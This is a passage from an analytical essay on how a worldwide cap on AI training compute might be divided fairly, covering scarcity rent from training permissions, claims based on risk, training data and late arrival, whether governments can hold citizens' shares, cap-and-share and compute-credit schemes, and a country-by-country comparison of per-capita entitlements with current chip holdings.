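### The permission to train

A cap would create a second good alongside chips: permission to train. In the invented world of Arden, Brask and Corvia, Arden's chips can do 8.0 units of training a year, but the treaty allows only 5.0 in the whole world. Arden's laboratories then need both a chip and a permission for every unit of training. Chip makers did not produce the permission, which is scarce only because of the treaty. A factory could double its output of chips without raising the total amount of training allowed.

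The permission also has its own price. In *Plan A*, a scenario in which governments cap the production of compute and robots, the United States may have 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Permits for all 80 million robots would then be worth about $16 trillion. A commentary on the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, suggests that even $200,000 is too low. These figures are fictional, but they show how much money a cap could create that nobody earned by building anything. Supporters of equal shares can claim only this money and leave the chips with their owners.

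A chip owner can reply that permission to use her chips is part of the property she already had, not a new good. Before the treaty, she could use them however she liked. Governments then took that freedom away, gave most of it to strangers and left her to buy it back.

Whether she is right depends on why the cap exists. Owning something doesn't include a right to endanger other people with it, which is why someone who owns explosives can't store them in a block of flats. If large-scale training puts everyone in danger, the cap takes away no right that chip owners had. If it doesn't, the cap has no justification, and there is no capped supply to divide.

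A cap on the world total would restrict a lot of harmless training as well as dangerous training, such as a hospital's model for reading X-rays. An owner who bought chips in good faith for such harmless work would lose something she was entitled to, and could reasonably ask for compensation or time to adjust. Her claim to a permanent share of the world's training permissions seems weaker, because her loss is limited to what she spent and expected to earn.

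Even if chip owners don't own the permission to train, humanity may not own it either. Nozick points out that believers in collective property must explain how it arises, just as believers in private property must. If the people of a region say that they jointly own its minerals, they have to show why they have rights over those minerals that people elsewhere lack. Anyone who says that the world's people own the permission to train needs a similar explanation, and people usually give one by comparing the permission with something more familiar.

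The comparison that would help supporters most is imperfect: that a cap divides up the limited danger from AI the world can tolerate, just as a carbon budget divides up the atmosphere's limited capacity for carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, but danger from AI doesn't add up in this way. A thousand small training runs might be harmless, while a single run with the same total number of operations produces a dangerous model. The oceans and forests would also absorb carbon dioxide without a treaty, whereas permission to train doesn't exist until governments create it, so it's difficult to argue that everyone already owned a share of it.

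A broadcaster owns its mast and studio but needs a licence to transmit, because two stations on one frequency would interfere with each other. American law lets companies use frequencies for limited periods but not own them. Individual citizens don't receive shares of the radio spectrum either. The public benefits through licence fees and the conditions that the government attaches, so this comparison suggests a claim to the proceeds, held by governments on the public's behalf. Regulators have also limited how much spectrum one company can hold. *LLM Harms* (2025) mentions proposals for similar "compute quotas", but these are meant to prevent monopoly and would not require equal shares.

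Fishing quotas are more favourable to existing users. Fishermen have bought boats and learned where to fish, and governments have often grandfathered them by allocating the first quotas in proportion to past catches. This is partly because a quota protects a stock of fish, so those who cut back now can expect larger catches later. A laboratory that trains less this year doesn't increase next year's supply of compute, so its restraint earns it less of a claim than a fisherman's does.

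In legal form, the closest match to a training permission is probably a permit in the American sulphur dioxide trading system. Under the 1990 law that set up the system, a permit is a limited authorisation to pollute, not a property right, and the government can withdraw it. A training permission would likewise exist because of a rule that governments could change.

This weakens the case for equal ownership but leaves another case for equal shares. A worldwide cap would bind everyone, including people in Corvia who have never seen a data centre, so governments should be able to justify its terms to all of them. As with the atmosphere, equal shares are the natural place to start unless someone has a better claim. A team working on a malaria vaccine could say that it needs more than its share, though it could also buy more permissions if they are tradeable and someone gives it the money.

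Arden might still say that it deserves more because it gives up the most. Permissions are valuable only because countries hold back, and under equal shares Arden cuts its training by 7.5 units while Corvia, which trains very little, cuts nothing. But if training at this scale is dangerous, giving Arden more for this reason would reward countries for how much danger they used to cause. Corvia also gives something up, since without the cap it could one day have used as much compute as it could afford.

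Supporters have also offered several positive reasons why everyone should have a claim, and each of them points to a different remedy.

### Bearing the risk

A large training run that could cause a catastrophe endangers people who never agreed to it and may get nothing from it. They have a strong complaint, but an equal share of compute is a strange remedy. Someone whose neighbour keeps explosives in the cellar wants them removed, or at least wants to be asked first. A right to keep the same quantity herself wouldn't make her any safer, and giving every country the means to carry out risky training runs could make everyone less safe.

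A veto fits the complaint much better. But if every person had one, a single objector could stop any run. Locke thought the consent of all mankind was too hard to get for gathering acorns, and it would be just as hard to get for training. A shared veto is more realistic. Sastry and colleagues' list of ways to enforce rules on compute includes multiparty control, under which a risky training run could go ahead only if several parties agreed. Governments could give some of those votes to countries without any AI industry. A country's vote would then depend on its exposure to the danger, and the country wouldn't need any compute to have one.

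The other possible answer is compensation. Suppose a run in the invented world has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of its billion people. If each would accept $10 to bear that risk, the developer owes $10 billion. But people in Corvia might accept $1 because they are poorer, so paying everyone the least they would accept would give the most to people in Arden. Equal payments follow only if everyone's life counts the same regardless of income. Most people would accept that as a moral principle, even though markets don't follow it.

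Compensation has limits too. If the danger is that everyone dies, the developer has to pay in advance, because there will be nobody to pay afterwards. The developer might also owe nothing to people for whom the benefits outweigh the risk. The French socialist Charles Fourier held that civilisation owed people a guaranteed minimum in return for freedoms it had taken from them, such as the freedom to hunt and gather. Nozick replies that it owes this only to people who have lost more than they gained. A developer could make the same argument about anyone who gets cheaper medical care from AI, although it would have to be right about the size of the risk.

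### Writing that trained the models

AI companies train their models on text and images that very many people produced. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives the public a moral claim. They write that large models couldn't exist without publicly produced knowledge, and that patents and copyrights expire because society treats knowledge as eventually belonging to everyone. On this argument, a company that sells the results only to people who can pay is privatising a benefit that the public created.

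Crowcroft and colleagues mainly compare access to AI with public libraries, which let anyone read a book whatever their income. Library users don't own a share of the printing press, and Crowcroft and colleagues likewise claim a right to use AI systems and their outputs, not a right to shares of hardware. They suggest dividing the available service by rules such as max-min fairness, which raises the smallest allotments first and can give people unequal amounts even when they hold equal rights. If three people want 2, 4 and 10 units of a service that can supply 10, equal division would offer each of them 3.33, and the first person would leave some unused. The max-min rule gives them 2, 4 and 4.

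Payment for data would be more unequal still, because people contribute very different amounts. A novelist may have supplied a million words, and an illiterate farmer none. English speakers have supplied far more than speakers of small languages, and Crowcroft and colleagues report that AI systems still serve English speakers best. If companies paid by the word, they would pay the least to the people AI serves worst.

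Supporters of an equal claim could answer that no one can trace what a model learned from each person. A model would hardly change if one novelist's work were removed from its training data, though nothing would be left if everyone's were. It draws on whole languages and bodies of knowledge, many of whose authors are dead, so perhaps the living should inherit that contribution equally. This is a reasonable argument for a common fund, but not for a share of compute, and it covers only people who wrote for the public without pay. Companies have also paid many people to label training data, a market that Sastry and colleagues put at $5 billion in 2023. Much of that work goes to developing countries because wages there are lower. Those workers may have a complaint about their wages, but it is separate from a claim to a shared inheritance.

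It is also unclear what the writers have lost. An author can still publish and sell an essay after a company trains a model on it. If the author loses customers to the model, the author has a case for payment. Someone who posted a restaurant review years ago and forgot about it has a much weaker case, though it might still seem fair to let that person use the model.

The claim crosses borders. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the country where an AI company is based does not have the only legitimate claim to its profits, because those profits may also depend on workers, data contributors, public research and natural resources in many other countries. It lists royalties, treaties and internationally governed funds as possible responses, without choosing between them. These would all distribute money, whereas the same claim could also be met by guaranteeing basic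 access. Either approach could work with or without a cap on training.

### Minerals, electricity and public research

Every chip contains silicon, copper and other materials that nobody made, and running it takes land, water and energy. If the earth belongs to everyone in common, a small part of each chip might too. Locke would disagree, since he thinks that people who have a common right to dig for ore own whatever they dig up.

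Other philosophers think that everyone has a claim to natural resources, but they don't conclude that everyone should get an equal portion. Charles Beitz starts from equal claims to the world's resources, then allows inequalities that help the worst-off, because he wants every society to have a fair chance of meeting its people's needs. Thomas Pogge proposes that governments pay a small part of the value of the resources they use or sell into a fund for the world's poor. Mathias Risse believes that humanity owns the earth in common, and that everyone should therefore be able to meet their basic needs from it. Applied to compute, Risse's view would support a guaranteed minimum, and Pogge's a kind of tax.

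The tax on chips would be small. To see how much is at stake in arguments about original ownership, Nozick suggests measuring how much of all income comes from raw materials and unimproved land rather than from what people have done with them. For an advanced chip the proportion must be low, because most of its price pays for design, manufacturing and profit. If a chip sells for $30,000 and its raw materials are worth 1% of that, the common claim covers $300. Electricity and water would add to this over the chip's life, but people make the same claim about steel and aluminium, so it isn't specific to AI.

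Public research is a more important ingredient. Governments paid for much of the science behind computers and AI, and taxpayers might expect something back. However, those taxpayers are mostly in countries that already have the most compute, so a return on their investment would go largely to them. Researchers also published most of the results, which other countries could use for free.

Governments sometimes buy compute for public use, which gives individuals a clearer claim to it. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Union opened its shared supercomputers to AI training in 2024 through its "AI Factories", and American planners have proposed a national pool of computing and data for researchers. Even here, citizens don't each get the same number of hours. Users normally apply, and the operators choose among them. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing*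 (2026), which considers how to share another scarce kind of public machine, notes that who has a legitimate claim, and how strong it is, depends partly on the law under which the public body provides access. Taxpayers who helped buy a public machine can expect fair rules for its use, but they may never run a program on it.

### Arriving late

Poorer countries could object that rich ones built powerful AI while there was no limit, and now want to impose one before anyone else can do the same. Under grandfathering, the cap would protect existing users from competitors. Developing countries make a similar complaint about emissions limits.

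Nozick's theory usually favours owners, but here it can help countries that own very little, because he takes into account the loss of a freedom to use something. Before the cap, Corvia was free to buy chips and train models of any size. If the treaty gives Arden four-fifths of the permissions and punishes Corvia for exceeding its allowance, Corvia loses that freedom as well as an opportunity to buy. By extension, Arden would owe Corvia compensation if this leaves Corvia worse off.

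How much worse off the cap makes Corvia depends on what it would have done without the cap. In the first year it may be only slightly worse off, because it has few data centres and couldn't have used many more permissions. An example from Nozick suggests how its claim might grow. Someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first he deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, and Nozick thinks this could justify limiting the finder's rights, for instance by preventing him from leaving the supply to his heirs.

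Applied to compute, the example supports letting early users keep an advantage at first, then reducing it at the rate other countries would have caught up without the cap. Under Meyer's similar plan for emissions, heavy emitters would move to equal per-capita shares over time. But the latecomers' argument doesn't show that the final shares should match population. A country that would have become a major AI power without the cap could claim more than its population share, and a populous country with little prospect of building data centres could claim less. The argument also gives individuals a claim only through their countries.

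The comparison with emissions also fails because past emissions used up room in the atmosphere that later emitters can no longer have, while past training did not use up anything that later developers need. If anything, it made later development easier, because early developers published methods and released some of their models. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that many AI products are already available almost everywhere, and market forces alone might spread more of the benefits.

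Dennis and colleagues also explain that this may not be enough, because most countries could come to depend on foreign AI for growth and public services while having little influence over how companies develop it. They call the alternative technological self-determination. It requires a country to have some ability to build its own systems, or at least to adapt them, so it is the only one of the four grounds that directly supports a claim to compute. The claim is to a guaranteed minimum, enough for a country to have a real choice, and a small country might need far more compute per person than a large one to reach it.

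### Wanting what AI does

Every argument for giving people compute faces the problem that people don't want compute for its own sake. They want a diagnosis, a translation or a tutor for their children, just as they want warm homes and not carbon emissions. Amartya Sen made the general point that what matters is what people can do with goods.

The small size of individual shares is a worse problem for compute than for emissions. An emissions permit for a few tonnes is enough to heat a house, but nobody could train a useful modern language model with one person's share of compute. In the invented world, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use the yearly entitlements of 200 million people, twice the population of Arden. People would have to pool their shares or sell them, and schemes to hand out compute credits to individuals would face the same difficulty.

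People don't each need their own training run. A trained model can serve users in every country, though serving them takes more chips. Splitting training compute equally among countries could produce many mediocre models instead of a few good ones that everyone could use. Someone who cares only about getting good medical advice should prefer the few good models, provided she can use them.

Supporters of a claim to compute have the most to say about that condition. A company can raise its prices, restrict its best models to certain customers or leave a country altogether. Governments can threaten to cut off access, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit-sharing schemes. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* describes a similar worry that citizens who depend on a basic income from the state have too little control over the equipment that produces the wealth.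 A right to receive something is less secure than control over its source. As an extreme illustration, Epoch AI considers giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a switch to shut it down, a proposal it admits sounds absurd.

Income matters too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models an economy in which AI can eventually do every essential task without people. Production then depends mainly on physical equipment, including chips and robots, and the share of income that goes to its owners rather than to workers rises towards 100%. People with no claim on the equipment or its earnings would have trouble paying for AI services. A tax on those services would help at first, but in the model the software's share of income also falls towards zero, so the tax would eventually raise very little relative to the economy.

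However, people wouldn't have to own chips to share in the earnings. In the same model, taxing income from equipment and paying the revenue out equally to everyone spreads income much as spreading ownership of the equipment would. The survey suggests that ownership may be harder to undo, because the owners of taxed equipment would have reasons to move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. This difference matters for how governments secure people's claim to the earnings, but it doesn't justify giving everyone the same amount of compute.

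So the objection defeats an equal individual claim to compute itself, but not to the value of the permissions. Someone who will never train a model can still use the money from selling or renting out permissions, whether they spend it on AI services or anything else. Chip owners would keep what their hardware earns. Each person would have an equal claim to the scarcity rent, because no producer created it and the same limit applies to everyone.

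This claim is weaker than the one about the atmosphere. It exists only while there is a cap, and governments could reduce it to compensate owners for harmless uses they had to give up. It also faces Caney's question of why this money should be divided equally when other money is not. The best answer is probably that the cap creates a new sum with no established owner, and governments have to give it to someone. People could be entitled to a voice in decisions about dangerous training runs and to a minimum of access to AI even if governments shared out the permissions differently, because those claims rest on separate grounds.

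## Whether governments can hold their citizens' shares

The per-capita rule gives permissions to governments in proportion to their populations. It doesn't pay individuals, even though their best claim under a cap is to an equal part of the scarcity rent.

Adding up citizens' equal shares correctly gives the size of a country's quota, but it does not settle who should hold that quota. If a bus company owes forty pupils a refund and gives the full amount to their teacher, the money still belongs to the pupils.

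Supporters of national quotas therefore have to assume that everyone has a government that will join the treaty, and that this government has the right to hold their share and will use it for their benefit. These assumptions hold for some people but are plainly false for others. An equal claim for each person could also be met in other ways, such as by an international agency that sells the permissions and sends everyone the same amount of money.

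Someone could defend national quotas by arguing that the claims belong to countries, not individuals. But then it is unclear why a country's quota should depend on its population. Countries that are equals might expect equal amounts, as some international bodies already give them.

### What a government might do with its quota

Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein raised this problem for emission permits in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009). A treaty would give the permits to governments, and nothing guarantees that governments would pass the benefit on to their people.

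Suppose that in the invented world of Arden, Brask and Corvia, permission for one unit of training (10²⁷ FLOP) sells for $2 billion. Corvia's quota of 3.0 units is then worth $6 billion a year, or $10 for each of its 600 million people. If the six million members of the ruling party keep half, they get $500 each and everyone else gets about $5. In Arden, which is much richer, an honest government could pay everyone $10. Most Corvians would then get about half as much as people in Arden, even though the two countries have equal per-capita shares.

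This can happen without corruption. A government might give its permissions free to local AI companies, which would mainly benefit their shareholders. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reports that the Gini coefficient in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

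Many of the shareholders may also live abroad. The survey's model of a country behind the technological frontier excludes foreign-owned equipment when calculating what residents earn from the country's equipment. If foreign companies own 80% of Corvia's data centres and receive 80% of its free permissions, they get $4.8 billion of the $6 billion, and Corvians recover only what their government can tax.

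A government might also hoard its quota. Corvia's army could keep all 3.0 units in reserve even if it had no data centres to use them, and ordinary Corvians would receive nothing. Some might approve, since less training could mean less danger, but the government would have decided without consulting them.

Thomas Pogge argues that being able to sell a country's natural resources gives people a reason to seize power by force. Whoever controls a country can usually sell its oil, and buyers abroad treat the sale as valid however the seller came to power. Pogge calls this the international resource privilege. Compute permissions could strengthen the incentive, because a ruler could sell a quota with a signature, without the wells, workers and port needed to sell oil.

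### People without a government to hold their share

The United Nations refugee agency counts about 4.4 million stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, and believes the true number is much higher. Many are Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people to whom Myanmar denies citizenship. About a million Rohingya live in camps in Bangladesh. If a treaty counted people where they live, Bangladesh would receive permissions on behalf of refugees whom it largely bars from working. If it counted citizens, no government would receive any permissions for them.

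Migrants usually have a government, but not always one that serves them where they live. Nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's residents are foreigners, many of them workers from India and Nepal. If quotas were based on residents, most of Qatar's would be for people who can't vote there and whom its government expects to leave. Counting citizens instead would give those workers' shares to India and Nepal, whose governments might find it hard to get any benefit to people working abroad.

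Taiwan is a harder case because it is home to the chip manufacturer TSMC. It has about 23 million people, just under 0.3% of the world's population. The People's Republic of China claims the island but has never governed it. If the treaty counted the Taiwanese as part of China, the Chinese government would receive permissions for people it can't tax or pay, and would be responsible for data centres it can't inspect. If Taiwan got its own quota as a country, China might refuse to sign. Leaving Taiwan out would deprive its people of their share and leave its computing outside the cap.

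Other treaties have included Taiwan without settling whether it is a state. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it takes part in managing Pacific tuna as a "fishing entity". A compute treaty could similarly admit any authority that controls the data centres in its territory. That would probably work for Taiwan, but it would reward an army that had just occupied someone else's land. It would also not help the Rohingya, who control no territory.

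### Why a treaty needs states

The main reply to these objections is that only states can sign and enforce a treaty. A farmer in Corvia can't inspect a data centre, cut off its power or prosecute its owner.

This is a good reason to make governments responsible for enforcing the cap, but it doesn't follow that they should own the permissions. A government can run an honest land registry without owning the land. Governments may refuse to enforce a treaty that gives them nothing in return, but that is a reason to pay them for enforcement, perhaps with part of the revenue.

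A better reply is that governments can do things with a large sum that individuals can't do with small ones. Corvia might get more from spending $6 billion on its electricity grid than from making 600 million payments of $10. If the goal is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to build or adapt its own AI, the country needs the quota as a whole. This argument is strongest where people can remove a government that wastes the money.

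Where they can't, the treaty could require governments to sell permissions at public auctions, publish the accounts and spend the proceeds on agreed purposes. It could also limit them to selling one year's permissions at a time, so that a departing ruler couldn't sell the next twenty years' worth. Making permissions expire after a year would also discourage hoarding.

The World Bank tried something similar when it supported an oil pipeline from Chad. In 1999 Chad passed a law that reserved most of its oil revenue for areas such as health and education and set aside a tenth for future generations. Once the money began to arrive, the government abolished the savings fund and added security to the list of permitted spending. In 2008 Chad repaid the Bank's loans early, and the Bank withdrew. A compute treaty might influence governments for longer, because they would need a new quota every year.

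But withholding a quota punishes the people the conditions are meant to protect. The treaty's administrators could instead sell the permissions and keep the money in trust, but they would then need a way to spend it. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves and later moved half of it to a fund in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people. The fund paid them nothing in its first two years.

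### Cap and share

In 2005, the Irish think tank Feasta proposed a way to pay people directly. Under "cap and share", an authority limits how much fossil fuel companies may produce and lowers the limit each year. Companies buy permits, usually at auction, and everyone receives an equal part of the revenue. Fuel becomes more expensive, but people who use little of it receive more than they pay in higher prices, while heavy users lose money overall.

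The economist Adrien Fabre worked out a global version in 2024. Everyone over 15 would receive about €44 a month at first. He estimates that this would end extreme poverty, which he defines as having less than €2 a day and which affects some 700 million people. The plan would move 1.2% of world output from the 29% of people with above-average carbon footprints to the other 71%, and those who lost money would rarely lose more than 2.5% of their income. Majorities in Europe and the United States have backed a similar plan in surveys.

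For compute, an international agency would auction the 5.0 units of training to laboratories anywhere in the world and divide the $10 billion among a billion people. Corvians would receive $6 billion between them, the same as their national quota is worth, but the money would not pass through their government. Without national quotas, the agency also wouldn't need an attribution rule, because whoever ran the training would have to buy permission. Stateless people and the Taiwanese could receive payments without anyone having to decide which country they belong to.

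However, Corvia might end up with money but no AI training of its own, which wouldn't satisfy people who want technological self-determination. The treaty could deal with this by reserving a modest quota for each country's universities and public services, then auctioning the rest.

Another problem is that the payments are small. The compute payment in this example is $10, whereas Fabre's would exceed €500 a year. If it cost $3 to identify each person and send the money, the scheme would lose 30% of its revenue. The agency could pay every five years instead, or wait until the permissions became more valuable.

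To work across borders, cap and share would need a worldwide register listing each living person once. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many of them are the poor and stateless people whom direct payment is supposed to reach. Recipients would also need a phone, a bank account or a local office to collect cash from. Governments would have to let the money in, and even then they could take it back by raising taxes or cutting other benefits.

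Direct payment would not make the treaty much easier to sign either. If Arden's laboratories bought 4.0 units, they would pay $8 billion and Arden's residents would get back only $1 billion. Fabre's plan already makes an exception to its own rule so that more middle-income countries will join. It includes a mechanism to prevent such countries, including China, from paying in more than they receive. A compute scheme would probably need exceptions too, and the United States, which would pay in the most, would be the country most likely to ask for one.

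### Compute credits for individuals

Other proposals would give people computing instead of money. *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (Zhu, 2023) proposes giving everyone in the world a set amount of free computing for AI research and development, along with current models, datasets and tools that they could use on a phone without knowing how to program. Large cloud companies would supply the computing, open-source developers would help choose the models and tools, and governments would coordinate the scheme through international agreements.

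Zhu sees two advantages of free computing over a basic income: it wouldn't cause inflation, and it wouldn't discourage work, because people benefit only when they use it. The inflation concern doesn't apply to cap and share, which hands out money that companies have already paid. Requiring people to use the computing is also a weakness, because a farmer with no interest in developing AI gets $10 under cap and share but nothing of value under Zhu's scheme.

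Zhu doesn't specify how much computing each person should get, but giving eight billion people even one hour a month on an H100 would keep about 11 million H100s running constantly. That is more than half the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, though the chips differ in power. Cloud companies are unlikely to give away that much just to attract paying customers, one of the benefits Zhu says they would get.

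Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a version that people could sell. *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (Business Insider, 2024) reports that he called it "universal basic compute" in May 2024. Everyone would get a share of the computing behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot notes that he gave no further details.

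Altman has since returned to the idea. His essay *Three Observations*, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (February 2025) covered, mentions a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth but suggests that making AI cheaper might be enough. By July, according to Harvey's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (2025), he was proposing to divide part of the world's AI capacity equally among all people, who could use, sell or pool their shares. He prefers this kind of stake to a monthly cheque because he thinks people want some control over the future.

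Altman's scheme covers computing for running finished models, not permission to train new ones. It could therefore exist without a training cap, and governments couldn't use it to decide how to divide one.

Letting people sell their credits would help the farmer, but she might sell too cheaply. In 1992 the Russian government gave almost every citizen a voucher of equal face value to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for quick cash, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the wealth. Yearly credits would be safer, because someone who sold one too cheaply would get another the next year.

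Credits would need the same register of people as cap and share. Altman co-founded a project, now called World, that scans people's irises to give each person a single digital identity, but Kenya suspended its registrations in 2023 over privacy and security concerns. Credits would also need a common unit, since an hour on one chip or a thousand words from one model can be worth far more than the same amount from another. Companies would also have to honour the credits everywhere. In 2024 OpenAI blocked users in China from connecting their software to its models, so if everyone on Earth had been given a credit, it would have been worthless to more than a billion people unless they could sell it abroad.

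## Which countries would gain and lose

The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about 72% of the AI computing power that chip makers have supplied since 2022. If governments capped the world total at its present size and divided it by population, the United States would be allowed about 6% of what it has now. China would be allowed 1.7 times what it has, and India eleven times.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The ratios, entitlements, break-even points and payments here are calculated from published estimates of compute and rounded United Nations population estimates for 2025. Using a different baseline year for population would change some of them.

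### Where the chips are

The American figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts China's share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI introduced this estimate in October 2026, using customs records and data on domestic production. Very few countries make AI chips, so most countries have roughly what they imported minus what they re-exported.

The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts the US share of the world's new computing power at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

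Figures for other places are much less reliable. A Hindi explainer on AI from ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6% without naming a source. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the European Union below 5%, but it also gives the United States 75% and China 15%, so its figures don't come from the customs estimate.

The bank's customs-based estimate for the United States matches an older Epoch AI database of clusters, which are large groups of linked chips, but China's share could be one and a half times the bank's estimate. As of May 2025, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, with marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, warn that the Chinese figure is a lower bound because it includes only verified systems.

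Customs records are unreliable for chips that pass through one country on the way to another. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would count most of those servers as still in Malaysia.

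Smuggling is the largest known gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first counts diverted chips reported in indictments and press investigations, then scales the total up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by each one's probable sales. These methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and a weighted combination gave 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of all China's compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. If the customs estimate missed all 660,000, China's true share would be about 13%. If it missed 1.6 million, the share would be about 17%, almost exactly China's share of the world's population.

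Retired chips have only a small effect on the world total, because the stock has grown so fast. Nvidia and Google delivered about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023, according to a sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Even if owners had scrapped all of them, the world total would fall by only about 8%. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* has other limitations, since it tracks only five chip designers and counts chips on delivery, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

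China's position also depends on the unit used. It received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to Banyan Hill, but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its share at around 11% when measured by the chips' electrical power. If a treaty counted chips rather than H100-equivalents, China would already have slightly more than its per-capita share.

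None of these estimates separates training from other uses, so the calculations apply the cap to all AI chips. If large training runs are more concentrated in the United States than AI chips in general, the United States would probably lose an even larger fraction of its training compute under a cap on training alone.

### Shares in H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide in May 2026, or one for roughly every 410 people. That count may be too low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total above 15 million in January, but Epoch AI's smuggling report equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the stock, which implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. A larger stock would raise all the quantities in the table proportionally without changing the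 percentages or ratios.

The table gives quantities in millions of H100-equivalents. The entitlements assume a cap of 20 million.

| Country | Share of population | Share of compute | Compute share ÷ population share | Has now | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 72% | 17 | 14.4 | 0.84 |
| China | 17.2% | 10% | 0.58 | 2.0 | 3.44 |
| India | 17.8% | 1.6% | 0.09 | 0.32 | 3.56 |
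| European Union | 5.5% | under 5% | under 0.91 | under 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | no estimate | – | – | 0.58 |
| Brazil | 2.6% | no estimate | – | – | 0.52 |
| Japan | 1.5% | no estimate | – | – | 0.30 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.14% | no estimate | – | – | 0.028 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | no estimate | – | – | 0.014 |

The United States now has one H100-equivalent for every 24 people, China one for about 700 and India one for about 4,600.

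A country loses under this cap only if it has more than its entitlement, so the last column is useful even for countries without an estimate. Nigeria would lose only if it had more than 580,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice India's figure, which is very unlikely. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford study that found data centres for advanced AI in only 32 countries. The World Bank calculates that the United States has 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country. AI chips may be distributed differently, but if they followed the same pattern, Nigeria would have about 50,000 H100-equivalents and Brazil about 45,000. Both would then gain about as much as India in proportion to what they have.

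Japan could gain or lose, and so could the EU if the cap were a little tighter. Small countries with large data centres are more likely to lose. Malaysia, with about 36 million people, would be allowed some 88,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 700,000 added between January and October 2026 in Malaysia and on the Indonesian island of Batam, nearly all of them in the Malaysian state of Johor. Malaysia would have to give up most of its new industry or pay to keep it, although it is much poorer than the United States.

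### The break-even cap

The ratio in the table is also the size of cap at which each country breaks even. Let S be the world's present stock, k a country's share of it, and p its share of population. The country now has k × S. If governments set the cap at m times the present stock, the country's entitlement is p × m × S. It gains when

p × m × S > k × S, which means m > k / p

The size of the stock drops out, so only the two shares matter.

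The United States gains only if the cap is more than 17 times the present stock, or about 340 million H100-equivalents. No plausible treaty meant to slow AI down would start with a cap that high. China gains if the cap is above about 0.6 times the present stock, and India gains if it is above 0.09 times.

A country that would gain chips under the formula could still lose them if the cap were low enough. If governments halved the world's stock to 10 million chips, China would be entitled to 1.72 million, less than the 2.0 million it has. The EU would be entitled to 550,000, which might be more or less than it has. India's entitlement would still be more than five times its present stock. If governments cut the total to 1 million, however, even India would have to give up almost half of its chips.

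India's break-even cap of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents would take the world back only to its early 2024 supply, according to Epoch AI's table of chip sales. Some people who want to stop the development of more powerful AI might consider that cap too high.

The countries outside the United States together have 28% of the world's compute and about 96% of its people, so their break-even cap is 0.29 of current supply. A treaty that cut the world's compute by 70% would therefore leave them with slightly more than they have now.

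The American ratio is so high that no likely error would change the result. India's 1.6% figure has no named source, but Mint's *The great compute buildout* quotes Boston Consulting Group's estimate that India has 3% of the world's data-centre capacity of all kinds. At 3%, India's break-even cap would still be only 0.17. The uncertainty matters most for China, whose ratio ranges from 0.58 on the customs estimate to 0.87 on the cluster data. Negotiators would see a cap between those values as a gain for China if they accepted the customs estimate and as a loss if they accepted the cluster data.

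If shares were based half on population and half on grandfathering, the break-even cap would fall to 1.9 for the United States and rise to 0.74 for China and 0.17 for India.

### Compared with a future without a cap

Governments deciding whether to sign would also ask what to expect if nobody signed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) specifies that this compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2025. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown at nearly the same rate since 2024, about 2.5 times a year.

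If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and a country keeps the same share of it, then after t years the country is better off under a fixed cap only if

m > (k / p) × gᵗ

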